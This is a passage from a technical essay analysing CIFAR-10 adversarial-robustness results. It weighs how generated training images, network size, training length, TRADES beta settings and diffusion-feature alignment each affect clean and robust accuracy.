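Clean accuracy varies by 7.96 points across these rows, more than the whole gain since 2018, while the network's depth and width stay the same. Robust accuracy rises with clean accuracy in nearly every step, so a lower β alone can't explain the gains.

The number of images explains little of the difference in clean accuracy. Using 100 times as many DDPM images raised it by only 0.20 points. Clean accuracy was 2.36 points higher with half a million web photographs than with 100 million DDPM images, and robust accuracy was almost equal. With 50 million EDM images, clean accuracy was 4.51 points higher than with 100 million DDPM images. What the images looked like, or how they were labeled, seems to have mattered more than how many there were.

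### The same images with different networks

The best comparisons of network size are between models from the same paper trained with the same kind and number of extra images. Each row of the next table compares two such models. The smallest network, PreActResNet-18, is an 18-layer residual network much narrower than the wide ones.

| Extra images | Smaller network | Larger network | Clean, smaller → larger | Robust, smaller → larger |
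|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | WRN-34-20 | WRN-70-16 | 85.64 → 85.29 | 56.82 → 57.14 |
| 500,000 web photographs (2020) | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | 89.48 → 91.10 | 62.76 → 65.87 |
| 1 million generated (2021) | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | 83.53 → 87.33 | 56.66 → 60.73 |
| 1 million generated (2021) | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | 87.33 → 88.54 | 60.73 → 64.20 |
| 1 million generated (2021) | WRN-70-16 | WRN-106-16 | 88.54 → 88.50 | 64.20 → 64.58 |
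| 1 million generated (2022) | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | 88.61 → 89.01 | 61.04 → 63.35 |
| 100 million generated (2021) | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | 87.35 → 87.50 | 58.50 → 63.38 |
| 100 million generated (2021) | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | 87.50 → 88.74 | 63.38 → 66.10 |
| 300 million generated (2024) | WRN-82-8 | WRN-94-16 | 93.11 → 93.68 | 71.59 → 73.71 |

In every pair, the larger network gained more robust accuracy than clean accuracy. Clean accuracy did not rise in the first and fifth pairs, but these are weak tests because the larger network had only about 1.5 times as many parameters. Four pairs compare WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many parameters. In those pairs, clean accuracy rose by 0.40 to 1.62 points and robust accuracy by 2.31 to 3.47 points.

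The WRN-94-16 at the top of the list is about seven times larger than the 2018 network, nearly the same ratio as in these four pairs. If size has the same effect between these two networks, it would account for between 0.4 and 1.6 of the 6.54 points of clean accuracy gained since 2018, or at most about a quarter. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the effect of size doesn't depend on the training images, and all four pairs used extra images.

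Comparing successive models in the tables gives a similar picture. Moving from the 2018 network to a larger WRN-70-16 with a better training method, but no extra images, changed clean accuracy by −1.85 points and robust accuracy by +13.10. Adding a million DDPM images raised them by 3.25 and 7.06 points, and ninety-nine million more raised them by 0.20 and 1.90. Replacing DDPM with EDM added 4.51 and 4.59. The final step, to a larger network with six times as many generated images, added 0.43 and 3.02. The steps that mainly changed the images account for a gain of 7.96 points of clean accuracy, and the others for a net loss of 1.42. A different order of steps would divide the gain somewhat differently, but the tables mostly lack the rows needed to measure by how much.

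Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-8 has 79 million parameters, less than a third of the 267 million in Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16. Its clean accuracy is 0.14 percentage points lower, a negligible difference, and its robust accuracy is 0.90 points higher. The smaller network made up for having fewer parameters by training on 300 million generated images instead of 50 million, with about the same amount of training computation.

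The leaderboard shows no clear sign that larger networks make better use of additional images, an interaction that would make it impossible to divide the gain between data and model size. When the number of DDPM images increased from 1 million to 100 million, clean accuracy rose by 3.82 points for PreActResNet-18, the smallest network, but by only 0.17 for WRN-28-10 and 0.20 for WRN-70-16. This evidence is weak because the rows come from two papers, and the second used much longer training.

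### What else changed between the rows

The comparisons suggest that the generated images affected clean accuracy more than network size did, and that network size affected robust accuracy more than it affected clean accuracy. Several other factors changed along with the images, though, and some can affect clean accuracy as much as network size does.

#### Training length

Wang and colleagues list the training settings of many earlier models next to their own. The WRN-70-16 without extra images trained for 200 epochs, the one with 1 million DDPM images for 800, and the one with 100 million DDPM images and the one with 50 million EDM images for 2,000 each. At 50,000 images per epoch, that is 10 million, 40 million and 100 million images processed. So the models with higher clean accuracy mostly also trained for longer.

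This weakens the comparison less than it might seem to. Because of robust overfitting, long training is only worthwhile with extra images, so part of its benefit can fairly be credited to them. The step from DDPM to EDM avoids the problem, since both runs used a WRN-70-16, batches of 1,024 and 2,000 epochs, and Wang and colleagues describe their method as almost the same as that of Rebuffi and colleagues. The EDM run did take its labels from the generator's class condition, while the DDPM run used a classifier's predictions, and the two probably differed in smaller settings too. Still, this is the safest step on the list to credit to the images. Wang and colleagues also tested generator quality directly, holding everything else constant.

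The last step, from 93.25% to 93.68% clean accuracy, is the least informative. The WRN-94-16 was larger than its predecessor, and its training used six times as many generated pictures and processed 500 million images instead of 100 million. The share of original photographs also fell, from one for every four generated pictures to one for every seven. The leaderboard doesn't separate the effects of these changes, and the gain is small in any case.

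#### The loss and the rest of the recipe

The choice of training loss alone changes clean accuracy by several points. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 on the 50,000 photographs with three losses. Plain adversarial training gave 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy, TRADES gave 82.74% and 51.91%, and MART, which treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones, gave 80.51% and 51.93%. Clean accuracy varied by 4.34 points, while robust accuracy varied by only 1.13. Clean accuracy was 2.11 points lower with TRADES than with plain adversarial training, which is close to the 2.22-point fall in the leaderboard's clean accuracy in 2019.

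Models that match in both network and images still differ in clean accuracy. Three entries from 2021 and 2022 use a WRN-28-10 network and a million generated images. Their robust accuracies lie within 0.31 points of each other, but their clean accuracies are 87.33%, 88.16% and 88.61%. Two WRN-70-16 networks trained with external photographs, from 2020 and 2021, reached 91.10% and 92.23%. The later one used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. A difference of about one point in clean accuracy between two papers may therefore come from the training recipe. A sevenfold increase in network size usually adds about as much, so only pairs from within one paper are useful for judging the effect of size.

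One row complicates the conclusion about extra images. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a WRN-34-10 with 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy, and the leaderboard lists no extra images, real or generated, for it. Its gain came from better augmentation of the original training images. It has about a sixth of the parameters of the WRN-70-16 that also trained on those images alone, but its clean accuracy is 3.42 points higher and its robust accuracy is 0.67 points higher. Adding a million DDPM images to the larger network's training data raised its clean accuracy by a similar 3.25 points, but raised its robust accuracy by 7.06 points. Some of the clean-accuracy gain from extra images may therefore be available without them, so a better training recipe is a possible explanation for higher clean accuracy, alongside data and model size.

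Wang et al. and Bartoldson et al. kept the smooth activation function and weight averaging that Gowal et al. used in 2020. These two techniques probably help explain why robust accuracy without extra images rose by 13.10 points between 2018 and 2020. Among the top models, architecture changes other than size have so far made little difference. The redesigned WRN-70-16 in *Robust Principles* (2023), trained with 50 million generated images, reached 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the ordinary WRN-70-16 trained with the same number.

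#### Trading robustness for clean accuracy

A ranking by clean accuracy alone would look very different. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained a WRN-28-10 with 10 million generated images and reached 93.69% clean accuracy. That is 0.01 points higher than the WRN-94-16 at the top of the leaderboard, which is about ten times the size and was trained with 30 times as many generated images. But the smaller network's robust accuracy is 63.89%, almost ten points lower. Clean accuracy alone therefore doesn't show the gains from larger networks and more generated images since 2023.

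The fairer comparison for this model is the WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues, which has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues' model has 1.25 points more clean accuracy than that network and 3.42 points less robust accuracy. Lowering β can raise clean accuracy by a similar amount with a smaller loss of robust accuracy, at least with other settings. When Wang and colleagues reduced it from 5 to 2, clean accuracy rose by 1.34 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.03. Two entries combine a robust network with a standard one, which takes them above 95% clean accuracy.

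Older rows show a more extreme trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A WRN-28-10 from 2019 has 92.80% clean and 29.35% robust accuracy, and a WRN-34-10 from 2020 has 93.79% and 0.26%, so it is not robust at all. This is why the comparisons above always give both numbers. Two models can be compared directly if one is better on both, as in the comparison of the EDM and DDPM networks. If one has higher clean accuracy and the other higher robust accuracy, the leaderboard alone doesn't show whether the first was trained on better images or just with a different setting.

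#### Which models get onto the list

The rows are also a selected sample. Researchers choose which runs to submit, and submissions are ranked by robust accuracy, so they tune for that. For example, Gowal and colleagues trained two models for each setting and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on held-out images, without selecting for clean accuracy. Across ten identical runs on the 50,000 photographs alone, clean accuracy varied by more than a point, so the 0.35-point difference between the WRN-34-20 and the WRN-70-16 could easily have gone the other way. With web photographs added, it varied by only ±0.25 points across ten runs, which makes the larger network's 1.62-point gain much more believable.

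The leaderboard also has no WRN-94-16 trained on the 50,000 photographs alone and no PreActResNet-18 trained with EDM images. It therefore does not show how much the newest generated images would help a small network, or how much clean accuracy the largest network would have without generated images.

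## Experiments that vary the training images

Besides training record-setting models, Wang and colleagues ran many tests on a single network, a WRN-28-10, so network size can't explain any difference between these tests. They mostly changed one thing at a time. Unless stated otherwise, they trained the network with TRADES at β = 5 for 400 epochs on a million EDM images, in batches of 512 with three original images for every seven generated ones.

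### The number of generated images

The table gives the best result during training for each size of the generated set, along with robust accuracy at the last epoch.

| Generated images | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
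| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 91.15% | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 91.25% | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million images raised clean accuracy by 6.58 points, and more than half of that came from the first 100,000. The next 49 million raised it by 0.11, which is within the normal variation between runs. Robust accuracy rose by 8.98 points with the first million and by another 1.18 with the next 49 million.

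Wang and colleagues think the curve flattens because a WRN-28-10 is too small to use so many images. Another possible reason is that 400 epochs are too few for the network to see most of a 50-million-image set. But that can't explain why clean accuracy is flat between 1 million and 10 million images, where the network has time to see them all. Wang and colleagues filtered the million-image set but not the larger ones, which may hide a small gain over that range.

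### Robust overfitting and the length of training

The last column of the table shows robust overfitting. Without generated images, the network performed best at epoch 91. By epoch 400, its robust accuracy had fallen by 9.08 points and its clean accuracy by 1.96. Over the same period, its training loss approached zero. In the end, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the 50,000 training images than on the test images, so most of the robustness it had learned did not carry over to new images.

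Standard training rarely has this problem, so researchers usually run it for as long as they can. They still debate why adversarial training differs. A common explanation is that 50,000 images are too few for adversarial training. The table supports this, because the fall shrinks steadily as the generated set grows and disappears by 500,000 images.

The usual remedy is early stopping. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch, and kept the weights that were most robust to the attack. Early stopping limits the damage, but it does not make longer training useful. When they trained without generated images for 800 epochs instead of 400, the clean accuracy of the best weights fell from 84.41% to 83.60% and their robust accuracy fell from 54.57% to 53.13%.

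Longer training helps when there are enough generated images. In runs with 20 million images and batches of 2,048, clean accuracy rose from 91.27% at 400 epochs to 92.51% at 1,600, and was about level at 2,400 (92.58%). Robust accuracy at the same three lengths was 63.69%, 67.14% and 67.31%. The next table combines results from several of the paper's experiments to show the joint effect of training length and number of images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

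| Epochs | 1 million images | 5 million | 20 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91.13 / 63.35 | 91.15 / 64.05 | 91.17 / 64.27 | 91.24 / 64.53 |
| 800 | 91.43 / 63.96 | 91.87 / 65.53 | 92.08 / 65.66 | not run |
| 1,600 | not run | 92.16 / 66.34 | 92.51 / 67.14 | 92.27 / 67.17 |

Going from 1 million to 20 million images raised clean accuracy by 0.04 points at 400 epochs and by 0.65 points at 800 epochs. Training for 800 epochs instead of 400 raised it by 0.30 points with 1 million images and by 0.91 points with 20 million. Each change therefore helped more when combined with the other.

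The longer runs also used larger batches and a slightly higher share of generated images, but neither seems to matter much. In a separate test with 5 million images, raising the batch size from 512 to 2,048 added 0.17 points of clean and 0.29 points of robust accuracy. (The 512 run in that test reached 91.81%, well above the 91.15% in the table for what should be the same setting, so it probably trained for longer.)

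An epoch of training took 3.45 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, so 2,400 epochs took about 138 hours, or nearly six days. Generating 5 million images took about 11 hours on four A100s, so 20 million would take about 44 hours. In 2021, Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on four older processors to generate 1 million DDPM images.

The 2,400-epoch network has fewer parameters than the WRN-34-10 of 2018 (36 million against 46 million), but the leaderboard lists its clean accuracy as 92.44%, which is 5.30 points higher. That is about four fifths of the 6.54 points that separate the 2018 network from the leaderboard's top model. Most of the gain was therefore possible without a larger network, although it took 120 million processed images and several other improvements to the training method.

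### Image quality

Wang and colleagues changed the number of sampling steps to vary image quality while keeping the generator the same, since a diffusion model makes bad images when it takes too few steps. They did this with class-conditional and unconditional versions of EDM. A standard classifier with 96.15% clean accuracy labeled the unconditional version's images.

| Sampling steps | Class-conditional: FID | Clean | Robust | Unconditional: FID | Clean | Robust |
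|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% | 2.64 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% | 2.01 | 89.44% | 62.24% |

Lower FID went with higher clean and robust accuracy. Lowering FID from 35.54 to 2.48 added 2.04 points of clean accuracy, and lowering it further to 1.82 added 0.16, about the size of the variation between runs. Even the worst class-conditional images raised clean accuracy by 4.37 points over training without generated images. This was two thirds of the gain from the best images, but the worst images achieved only 38% of the best images' gain in robust accuracy. The worst images may also have been better than their FID suggests, because a classifier had first picked out the best fifth.

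FID can be a very poor guide to robust accuracy when the generators are of different kinds. Sehwag and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators and no original photographs. Images from one GAN with an FID of 4.61 gave 32.4% robust accuracy, while images from another with a much worse FID of 12.96 gave 43.5%.

### Class-conditional images and their labels

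Among images generated in 20 steps, class-conditional ones gave 1.36 points more clean accuracy and 0.90 points more robust accuracy than unconditional ones. The FID difference of only 0.14 can't account for this. Class-conditional images generated in 10 steps also gave higher clean and robust accuracy than unconditional images generated in 20, despite having a worse FID.

Labels are probably part of the explanation. A classifier labels the unconditional images, and it is sometimes wrong. The TRADES penalty doesn't use labels, so wrong labels should hurt clean accuracy more directly than robust accuracy, which fits the sizes of the two gains.

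This bears on the 2021 DDPM results, in which a million unconditional DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 by more than twice as much as its clean accuracy. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests what held clean accuracy back. They started with an unconditional diffusion model from 2021 and improved the generator in stages, training the same WRN-28-10 on a million selected images each time.

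| Source of the million images | FID | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional model from 2021, original sampler | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
| Same model, sampler from EDM | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |
| Unconditional EDM | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| Class-conditional EDM | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |

The accuracies in the first row are close to the 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy that DeepMind's researchers got from a million DDPM images with the same architecture. From the first row to the last, clean accuracy rose by 4.15 points and robust accuracy by 2.82. Better sampling, a better model and class conditioning each added 1.1 to 1.7 points to clean accuracy, so conditioning accounts for about a third of its rise.

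Wrong labels probably don't fully explain why conditioning helps. Sehwag and colleagues labeled their DDPM images with a much better classifier, with 99.0% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, but their WRN-34-10 still reached only 87.0% clean accuracy. If label errors had been the main problem, the WRN-34-10 should have done better, unless the classifier was much less reliable on generated images. A generator conditioned on a class may also produce clearer examples of it.

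### Telling a better model from a different setting of β

The β experiment of Wang and colleagues measures how much clean accuracy a researcher can gain by giving up robust accuracy while keeping the same images and network. This helps in comparing two models when one has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy.

| β | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
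| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Lowering β from 5 to 2 gained about 1.3 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost. Raising β above 5 reduced clean accuracy without increasing robust accuracy. A new method that gains clean accuracy is an improvement only if it loses less robust accuracy than lowering β would for the same gain.

Training with the five-step class-conditional images, which have a very poor FID of 35.54, gave 88.92% clean accuracy, compared with 88.09% for images from the 2021 model with the EDM sampler, which have an FID of 2.98. But robust accuracy was 3.68 points lower. Lowering β would have gained the same 0.83 points of clean accuracy while losing about 0.6 points of robust accuracy, so the images with the better FID were more useful.

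In the first table, going from 1 million to 50 million images added 1.18 points of robust accuracy but almost no clean accuracy. Lowering β could probably trade that robust gain for about 1.5 points of clean accuracy, so clean accuracy at a fixed β understates the benefit of the extra images. The 1.5-point estimate assumes the trade-off measured with 1 million images, since Wang and colleagues did not vary β with 50 million.

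The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy was probably steeper without generated images. DeepMind's 2020 comparison of plain adversarial training with TRADES implies a rate of about 1.9 points of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy. In one of Sehwag and colleagues' tests, adding ten million StyleGAN images raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 84.9% to 86.0% and lowered its robust accuracy from 53.1% to 52.5%. At DeepMind's rate, the images gave no benefit, because a small reduction in β would have had the same effect.

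Some settings improve both clean and robust accuracy. Label smoothing trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, and a smoothing value of 0.1 added 0.72 points of clean accuracy and 0.52 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried five methods of altering the training images (augmentation), including CutMix and one designed for adversarial training, but none of them helped. Clean accuracy stayed between 91.08% and 91.25%, and no method gave better robust accuracy than ordinary cropping and flipping. Augmentation can help a lot when there are only 50,000 photographs, so it may provide much the same benefit as generated images.

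### Real photographs and generated images from 2019 to 2023

The main experiments with real photographs date from 2019 to 2021, before EDM. They are useful as history and as a check on whether generated images affect training the way real ones do.

Carmon and colleagues also varied the number of web photographs and found diminishing returns, as in the later experiments with generated images. The first 100,000 photographs brought roughly half the benefit of all 500,000, though the researchers warn that they had trouble tuning the settings for each amount. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the first 100,000 EDM images brought 53% of the robust accuracy gain and 59% of the clean accuracy gain that 500,000 brought.

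Real photographs still improved robustness noticeably when Carmon and colleagues replaced half of the ones they had selected with random ones from the same web collection. With labels for only 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and pseudo-labels for everything else, they also obtained higher robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training did with all 50,000 labels.

Two years later, Sehwag and colleagues added ten million DDPM-generated images to the training data of a WRN-34-10, which raised its clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0% and its robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6%. Its robust accuracy was about a point higher than the Carmon network's 59.53%, but its clean accuracy was 2.7 points lower, even though the network was somewhat larger and trained on twenty times as many extra images.

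Their smallest network, a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, reached 84.6% clean and 55.7% robust accuracy when trained with DDPM images. A WRN-34-20 with 184.5 million parameters, trained without generated images, reached 85.3% and 53.4%. The generated images made up for a sixteenfold difference in size on robust accuracy, and nearly did on clean accuracy.

The same weakness appears on the leaderboard at a larger scale. The WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million DDPM images roughly matched the robust accuracy of networks trained with web photographs but had lower clean accuracy.

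EDM removed that disadvantage. DeepMind's WRN-28-10 from 2020, trained with 500,000 web photographs, had 89.48% clean and 62.76% robust accuracy. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of generated data, the same architecture trained with 500,000 EDM images had 90.76% clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy. The training recipes differed, for example in label smoothing, so the 1.28-point advantage in clean accuracy may not all come from the images, but there is no longer any sign that real photographs are better.

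New real images can still be valuable when they are used to train the generator. Wang and colleagues also tested Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Without generated images, a WRN-28-10 had 51.56% clean accuracy and 21.56% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised these to 53.62% and 23.40%. Using a million images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet instead raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%. A generator can pass on information from the real photographs it was trained on, and on Tiny ImageNet that information improved accuracy far more than extra samples alone.

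### Learning from the generator's internal features

Until recently, researchers used diffusion models in adversarial training almost only to generate images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use a diffusion model's internal features, which are the numbers it computes partway through removing noise from an image. They call the method diffusion representation alignment.

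1. Take a training image, add a little noise, and pass it through a frozen EDM model. Record the features at the narrowest part of the network, averaged over the image.
2. Attack the same training image as usual, and record the classifier's own features for the attacked version.
3. Pass the classifier's features through a small extra network that translates them into the format of the diffusion model's features.
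4. Reward the classifier for making the two sets of features point in the same direction.

The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(p(h(x+\delta)),\; g(x_t)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, $h$ gives the classifier's features, $p$ is the translating network, $g$ gives the diffusion model's features for the slightly noisy image $x_t$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists of numbers are proportional. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.2. The finished classifier needs neither the translating network nor the diffusion model, so it runs as fast as before. Training takes about 4% longer.

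Diffusion features may help because a diffusion model learns by recovering images from noise, which should make its features less sensitive to small changes in the input. Huang and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the frozen features. The classifier withstood very small attacks better than a normally trained network did, but it was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one, so the features are useful as guidance but can't replace adversarial training.

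The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

| Network | Generated images | Clean, without → with alignment | Robust, without → with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 → 92.32 | 63.35 → 64.09 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 → 93.17 | 67.31 → 67.86 |
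| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21 → 93.26 | 66.41 → 67.68 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 |

Both accuracies rose in every row, so a different setting of β alone does not explain the gains. The results with alignment are averages of three runs, and the clean accuracies varied by about 0.1 points. For several rows the comparison model comes from an earlier paper, but Huang and colleagues followed the same recipe. The method also helped on ImageNet, where it raised clean accuracy by about two points in networks already trained on other images.

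In the first row, alignment added 4.56 points of clean accuracy without any generated images. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a slightly smaller network needed between 100,000 and 200,000 EDM images to reach the same clean accuracy. The diffusion model was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs. Much of the benefit of generated images may therefore come from what the diffusion model learned about those photographs, and generating images may be only one way to pass that on.

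Huang and colleagues describe the features and the generated images as complementary, but the two also seem to overlap. Alignment raises clean accuracy by 4.56 points with no generated images, 1.20 with a million and 0.73 with 20 million. Some shrinkage is natural when there are fewer errors left to correct, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the share of clean errors that alignment removed also fell, from about 30% with no generated images to about 10% with 20 million.

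Huang and colleagues also tested which properties of the diffusion model matter. They trained a network with the same structure to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise, and used its features as the alignment target. Robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 64.09% using the diffusion model's features and 63.35% without alignment, so noisy inputs alone do not produce useful features. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, gave 91.59% clean accuracy, compared with 92.32% for those from the small EDM model. On ImageNet, features from three networks trained without labels or on captions made training collapse within a few epochs, even with a low alignment weight. Adversarially training the diffusion model's encoder as a classifier gave 87.77% clean and 55.76% robust accuracy, which was worse than alignment, and was 35% slower per epoch.

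### Whether image quality is the essential factor

Huang and colleagues suggest that quality may not be the most important factor in the success of generated images, although most researchers credit it. They leave the question open, and their evidence is indirect. For several trained networks, they counted how many independent directions in the final features a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Adding generated images to training lowered the number from 14 to 11. Aligning the network's features with the diffusion model's raised it to 42 without generated images and to 15 with them. Generated images seem to lead a network to classify by fewer, more dependable features. Huang and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones.

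Wang and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that EDM images help because some of them are hard to classify robustly. Their evidence was that accuracy on the training images falls as the generated set grows. This evidence is weak, because a network also does worse on its training images when there are too many to memorize, even if none of them are hard.

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, argued that the most realistic images are not the best ones for training. In a simplified two-class mathematical setting, they showed that a classifier learns best from artificial data whose classes lie further apart than those of the real data. In a simulation, such data gave higher clean and robust accuracy than the same amount of real data. They then modified a diffusion model to push the images in a batch apart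 in a learned feature space at each step of generation.

The modification had modest effects on CIFAR-10. With a million DDPM images for a WRN-28-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 86.86% to 86.30% and raised robust accuracy from 59.03% to 59.74%. With a faster sampler, it raised clean accuracy from 85.73% to 86.30%, but the 0.14-point gain in robust accuracy was within the variation between runs. Ouyang and colleagues state that their images gave better robust accuracy at every set size, but with 50,000 DDPM images the modification slightly lowered it, from 56.30% to 56.18%. Their idea that clear classes matter fits the advantage of class-conditional images better than it fits their own CIFAR-10 results.

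Image quality matters somewhat, since images with an FID of 35.54 gave 5.57 points less robust accuracy than the best images from the same generator. But the best images differ too little in FID for it to explain much of the remaining variation in clean accuracy. Among images with an FID below 2.7, whether the generator was class-conditional affected clean accuracy about eight times as much as the full range of FID within the class-conditional set.

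## Experiments that vary the size and design of the network

Mądry and colleagues base their argument that a robust classifier needs a larger network on a simple test. They took a small residual network and a copy with ten times as many channels in each main stage, and trained both on CIFAR-10 in two ways. The wide copy has roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

| Training | Test images | Small network | Wide network |
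|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Standard | Attacked with PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial | Attacked with PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Each network was trained both normally and adversarially, so the two versions can be compared directly. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the small network and 7.9 points in the wide one. Widening the network, with the same 50,000 photographs, therefore reduced the loss by 5.4 points. It raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points under adversarial training but only 2.5 points under standard training.

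However, the comparison started from a very small network, with only about half a million parameters, far fewer than any of the wide residual networks compared so far. The loss on attacked training images fell about fiftyfold, from 1.11 for the small network to 0.0218 for the wide one. The wide network could therefore fit almost every attacked image it trained on, but it still failed on more than half of the attacked test images. A still larger network had little left to gain on the training set, and the remaining problem was making the robustness generalize to new images.

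### Width and depth with and without extra photographs

In 2020 Gowal and colleagues noted that nobody had varied both the depth and the width of wide residual networks in a controlled way on CIFAR-10. They used plain adversarial training on twelve networks, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20, training each once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 web photographs added. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

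| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, web photographs | Width 15, web photographs | Width 20, web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 84.85 / 50.80 | 86.91 / 51.79 | 86.87 / 51.78 | 90.93 / 58.41 | 91.71 / 59.81 | 91.63 / 59.90 |
| 34 | 86.42 / 51.18 | 86.40 / 51.12 | 87.32 / 52.91 | 91.45 / 58.52 | 91.84 / 59.61 | 92.14 / 60.90 |
| 40 | 86.27 / 51.89 | 86.94 / 52.18 | 86.62 / 53.19 | 91.47 / 59.47 | 91.66 / 60.44 | 91.98 / 60.97 |
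| 46 | 85.98 / 52.02 | 86.73 / 52.74 | 87.22 / 53.24 | 91.71 / 59.40 | 91.78 / 60.56 | 92.08 / 61.14 |

The web photographs affected accuracy much more than network size did. Averaged over the twelve networks, they added 5.15 points of clean accuracy and 7.86 points of robust accuracy. The smallest network trained with the photographs had clean accuracy 3.71 points higher than the largest network trained without them, although the largest has about seven times as many parameters.

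From the smallest network to the largest, clean accuracy rose by 2.37 points without the extra photographs and by 1.15 with them. Robust accuracy rose by 2.44 points without them and by 2.73 with them. The extra data therefore roughly halved the gain in clean accuracy from a larger network but left the gain in robust accuracy about the same. The 2.37-point gain is probably too high, because the WRN-28-10 results are averages of ten runs, while the results for every other network are the better of two runs.

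Averages over whole rows and columns are steadier. Doubling the width from 10 to 20 raised clean accuracy by 1.13 points without the photographs and 0.57 with them, and raised robust accuracy by 1.31 and 1.78 points. Going from 28 layers to 46 raised clean accuracy by only 0.43 points in both cases, but raised robust accuracy by 1.21 and 0.99 points. Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters, whereas the extra layers less than double it, so depth added more robustness per extra parameter. Gowal and colleagues make the same point with two networks that each took about five hours to train. The WRN-46-15 was more robust than the WRN-28-20 by 0.96 points without the photographs and 0.66 with them, while their clean accuracies differed by no more than 0.15 points.

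### When a wider network is less stable

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) found that, with TRADES at a fixed β, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower perturbation stability. Perturbation stability is the share of images whose predicted class the attacker cannot change, whether or not that class is correct. Robust accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted class does not change under attack, so it could stall or even fall as width increased.

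The paper proposes that a wider network's output can change faster as the input moves away from an image, and supports this with a theoretical analysis of very wide networks. Its remedy is to raise β along with width. This is also a reason not to tune β on a small network and reuse the value on a large one, a common way to save computing time.

The results of Mądry and colleagues fit this account, although they didn't use TRADES. Widening their network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points, but the share of test images that it classified correctly but an attacker could flip also rose, from 35.7% to 41.5%, so robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. Doubling the width of Gowal and colleagues' networks didn't raise this share, which stayed at about 34% without the web photographs and fell from 32.4% to 31.2% with them. Their networks were all fairly wide already and used plain adversarial training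 with early stopping, so the effect of widening on this share may depend on the training method and the starting width.

Comparing networks at the same β can overstate the clean-accuracy gain from size. If the larger network needs a higher β to be as stable, retuning will remove part of that gain. The WRN-34-15 that the width study contributed to RobustBench has 87.67% clean and 60.65% robust accuracy. The smaller WRN-28-10 of Carmon and colleagues has 2.02 points more clean accuracy and 1.12 points less robust accuracy. Both were trained with external images. A higher β for the larger network would produce a difference in this direction, though the two training methods may differ in other ways.

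### Size and generated images in the same experiment

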